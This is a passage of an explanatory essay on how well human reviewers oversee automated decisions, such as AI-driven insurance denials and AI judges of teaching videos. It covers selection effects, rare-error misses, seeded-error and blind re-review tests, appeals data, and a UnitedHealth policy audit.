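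Even an excellent reviewer can find errors only in the files that the software sends them. Suppose a program handles 10,000 requests. It approves 8,000 itself, 160 of them wrongly, and sends 2,000 to a doctor with a recommendation to deny, which is wrong in 240 cases. If the doctor corrects all 240 errors, their measured sensitivity is 100%, but they have corrected only 60% of the program's 400 errors because nobody reviewed the files containing the other 160.

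A wrongly approved request may not matter much to a patient, although unnecessary treatment can do harm. The consequences are worse when the automatic decision is the harmful one, such as when a program that screens reports of child abuse closes a case that no person has seen. According to Sutter, doctors at insurers no longer review a random sample of the automatic approvals. Reviewing such a sample, as is done in cervical screening, is the obvious way to estimate what the software has missed.

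Software can also determine which parts of a file a reviewer sees. If a program summarises a 300-page medical record in one page and leaves out a failed course of physiotherapy, a doctor who reads only the summary may reasonably conclude that the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy. The doctor has used independent judgement, but on evidence that the program selected.

The reviewer's agreement means even less if the program learned from earlier reviewers' decisions. KFF Health News quotes Michelle Mello, a co-author of a Stanford study, warning that AI trained on a system with many wrongful denials might repeat them. A reviewer with the same habits as those earlier reviewers would find the program's recommendations sensible, so their agreement would be no more independent than that of the doctors who copied a colleague's letter.

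### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and don't reliably notice bias. He thinks the policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

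Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this approach promising.

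Defenders of human review can argue that it provides accountability as well as correcting errors. If a named doctor signs a denial, the patient knows who is responsible and can demand reasons. Under Arizona's rules, the patient can then appeal to the insurance company, and after that to an independent reviewer. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the British regulator's description of the new UK rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", which emphasizes what happens after the decision.

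This reply is strongest when appeals are easy and someone examines the case properly. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) describes a US federal inspector's report on requests to Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that cover older and disabled Americans. Federal rules require a suitably qualified health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. In June 2024, the 19 largest companies denied 65% of requests for long-term hospital care and 54% of requests for rehabilitation facilities. When patients appealed, the companies reversed 36% of the long-term hospital denials and 43% of the rehabilitation denials.

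The inspectors couldn't tell from the data how many denials were wrong, and reversal rates are as hard to interpret here as in disability benefits. But the appeals changed a great many outcomes that the first review had left in place. Patients typically waited in hospital for five or six days, and sometimes longer, while an appeal was decided. Many people never appeal, and ProPublica reported that Cigna had expected only about 5% of patients to challenge its batch denials.

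An appeal process doesn't depend on how carefully the first reviewer worked. A law could require automated denials to come with reasons, a named responsible official and a quick appeal to a doctor, without requiring anyone to sign each denial first. But a signature adds responsibility if the signer had the time, evidence and authority to refuse. Without those, Green's objection seems right, because the signer takes the blame for a decision they had no real chance to change.

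### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Even reviewers with enough time may do badly when there is seldom anything to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects, a simplified version of screening bags at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything gave up sooner, often before they would normally have found the tool.

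Some of these misses may have been slips of the finger. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer and found that most of the effect disappeared. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves.

Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later looked at the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

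Naito similarly expects people who review AI output to check less, and miss a larger share of the remaining errors, as systems become more accurate. Reading a disability report differs from searching a picture, so the percentages may not apply. But a reviewer who has accepted 200 sound reports in a row will probably read the next one less suspiciously.

In later experiments, people searching for rare targets also raised fewer false alarms. That trade-off is sensible if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but it is a bad one when a missed cancer matters more than ten unnecessary second looks.

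### How to test a reviewer

An organization can measure sensitivity directly by mixing known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, into real cases. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. An insurer could copy closed files, change a diagnosis or a dose in some of the copies, and add them all to the doctor's queue, as long as nobody acts on the results.

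A useful test needs enough planted errors to estimate the reviewer's sensitivity precisely. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The planted errors should also be as rare, varied and hard to see as real ones. If every fifth file is faulty, the reviewer will catch a larger share of errors than they would in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. A test that uses only swapped dates won't measure whether they can spot a poor diagnosis.

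*Blind re-review* tests how much the recommendation influences the reviewer. An institution removes the recommendation and the original decision from a sample of closed files and asks a second qualified reviewer to judge them. Another version keeps the recommendation but switches it in half of the files, chosen at random. Reviewers who judged only the evidence would approve about the same share of requests under either recommendation. If they instead approve 85% of requests marked "approve" and 30% of comparable requests marked "deny", the recommendation alone has changed the approval rate by 55 percentage points.

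Time per case is easier to measure but less informative. A doctor can't read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so a very short time is good evidence that no review took place. But a long time is only weak evidence of a review, because the doctor may have left the file open while doing something else. If an institution sets a minimum time, its staff may learn to wait before clicking.

Counting overrides can be misleading too. Suppose two reviewers each override 50 of 1,000 recommendations, or 5%. One corrects 40 errors and spoils 10 sound recommendations, which raises accuracy by three percentage points. The other corrects 10 and spoils 40, which lowers it by three. To tell them apart, experts have to judge a sample of the overridden cases, preferably without knowing what the reviewer or the AI system decided. They should also judge some of the accepted cases, to find errors the reviewers missed.

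### Noticing an error without changing the rating

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted false scores among an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos to test the experts checking them. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, from factual accuracy to pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had told them the AI could be wrong, but not that some scores were deliberately false. The final analysis included 26 planted scores that differed from the AI's original score by at least two points on a five-point scale.

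The experts disagreed with the AI in 44% of ratings where its score was a planted error and 10% of ratings where its score was correct. They caught 29% of errors of two points and 55% of errors of four points. But they revised their own scores almost as often when the AI was right (17% of ratings) as when it was wrong (21%).

The experts mostly ignored the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They had already scored each video themselves, so an expert who saw that the AI was wrong could properly leave their own score unchanged. These figures therefore don't mean that the experts noticed errors and then gave in to them. About 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the right one, which is about 11 ratings out of 312.

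When the AI's answer stands unless someone changes it, a reviewer who does nothing accepts it. An insurance doctor who doubts a recommended denial but doesn't override it has let the denial through, and a case manager who doubts a report but keeps its descriptors has let them stand. A test should therefore record the final decision as well as whether the reviewer noticed a problem, and an institution should make it easy to act on a doubt, perhaps by letting the reviewer escalate a case with one click.

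The experts' task would probably be harder in ordinary use than in the experiment, where more than a fifth of the scores they saw contained planted errors. They would expect far fewer errors from a good system. Suppose that 7% of an AI's scores are wrong, and that the experts catch wrong scores and object to right ones at the same rates as in the experiment. In 1,000 scores, they would object to about 31 of the 70 wrong ones and 93 of the 930 right ones, so only a quarter of their objections would be justified. That might be acceptable if an objection only escalates a score for further review, but not if it overrides the score.

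Dong and colleagues also excluded planted errors that people could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. One biology video contained a real mistake of this kind, placing the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted it as essentially correct before seeing the AI's comments, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge. They were experts in teaching, not biology, so a test limited to errors they could verify from the video would overstate how well they could audit its content.

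### An audit that left out the decisions

Insurers also commission audits of the rules their reviewers apply. In November 2026, UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, published a review of how its insurance arm writes medical policies, which set out when it will pay for a treatment. The review, *Care Services Management Report and Context*, says that two outside firms, FTI Consulting and Rubrum Advising, examined the company's procedures and nine sample policies. All nine met the review's criteria and had support from clinical research. The firms recommended better documentation and clearer wording.

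The review didn't examine how staff apply the policies, which Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, points out matters to more than 48 million people in the company's insurance plans. It also excluded costs, drug and behavioural health policies, and the completeness of the company's medical literature searches, according to Singh's *UnitedHealthcare Policy Assessment Urges Clearer Provider Guidance*. A policy could therefore have passed even if its writers had overlooked an important study.

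Suppose a company has a sound policy of paying for a back operation after six weeks of physiotherapy have failed. A doctor wrongly denies a request because the summary on the screen doesn't mention physiotherapy, although the patient's record contains three months of it. An auditor could read every policy the company had without finding this error, but a clerk who compared the denial with the full record might find it.

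Nine policies are also a small sample. Even if the firms had chosen them at random, nine passes out of nine would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% among the rest. To find out whether its reviewers make the right decisions, the company would have to draw a random sample of approvals and denials, including those no patient appealed, and give the full records to independent doctors who don't know what it decided.
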